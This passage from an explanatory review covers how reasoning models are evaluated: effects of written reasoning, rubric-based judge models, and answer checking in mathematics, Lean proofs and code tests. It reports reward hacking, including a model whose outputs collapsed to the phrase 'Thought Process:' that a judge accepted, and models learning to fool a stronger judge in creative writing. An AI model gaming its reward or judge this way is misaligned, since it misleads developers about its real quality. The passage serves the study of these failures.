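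*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports how 38 models did on a graduate economics exam. Those that wrote out reasoning before answering were more accurate overall, but an irrelevant clue hurt them as much as it hurt the rest. In 2024, an irrelevant detail about small kiwis in a math problem misled models in a similar way.

Even deleting the reasoning steps can confuse the effect of their content with the effect of their format. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides when to intervene. Without its written reasoning, the model intervened almost every time. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions, so much of the effect came from disrupting the expected format. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought the decisions closer to the original ones, so the content also had some influence.

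### Rubrics and judge models

Questions in law, medicine or writing often have no answer key that a program can check against. Developers can instead have another language model judge each answer, often with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give two points for asking the child's age and three for naming the symptoms that need urgent care. The judge decides which points the answer has earned, and the total becomes the reward.

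The judge can misread the answer, and the rubric can contain the wrong criteria. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak judge credited 10.3 percent of unmet criteria in medicine and 19.8 percent in science, as judged by a panel of stronger models. During medical training, the share of newly credited criteria that the model hadn't actually met rose from 39 to 65 percent. A strong judge prevented that rise, but a better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves out important criteria. When judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts.

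Models can also learn to exploit the judge. In one case, 94 percent of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In creative writing, models trained against a judge that reasons before scoring also learned to fool the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality, and they won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a public benchmark. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because nine leading models make such similar mistakes that they amount to about two independent votes.

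On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9, while models trained with rubrics written without them scored 32.0. Another method removes the judge and rewards a model when its reasoning makes a known good answer more probable. On general questions, this reward separated right from wrong answers much better than a rule-based checker did, though it gives too little credit to correct paraphrases.

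In these fields the reward and the test score are at least as hard to separate as in mathematics, because a language model often provides both. A higher score may reflect better medical advice or only a style that such models rate highly, and there is no answer key to check which.

### The case for checkable fields

Mathematics and code are still good fields for studying reasoning because they have answer keys. In the figures Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99 percent of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accept are right. The checkers reject 7 to 14 percent of right answers, mostly over format or notation, but researchers can find and correct for these errors. They can also generate new problems, as Wu and Mao did, or regrade old outputs, as Lyu did. Much of the confusion between ability and training came to light because of the answer keys. A similar formatting effect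 in essay grading would be far harder to detect.

Formal proof checking removes most of the guessing problem. A model working in Lean has to supply a complete proof, and Lean checks every step, so the model can't pass by guessing the right number. The computer-checked solutions to open problems in 2026 therefore can't be explained by lucky guesses or recall.

However, Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, and people still have to check that the statement matches what they meant. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that produced 4,833 findings across five benchmarks, 398 of them mechanically proven. The faults included statements that were vacuously true and others that were impossible to prove.

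Tests for programs are less strict than proofs. When researchers gave the HumanEval tasks 80 times as many tests, pass@k scores fell by as much as 19 to 29 percent. For 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests.

Even a perfect checker can't show how much of a model's ability came from RL and how much was there before. A Lean proof, for example, shows that the finished system solved the problem, but not whether the model could have solved it before RL.
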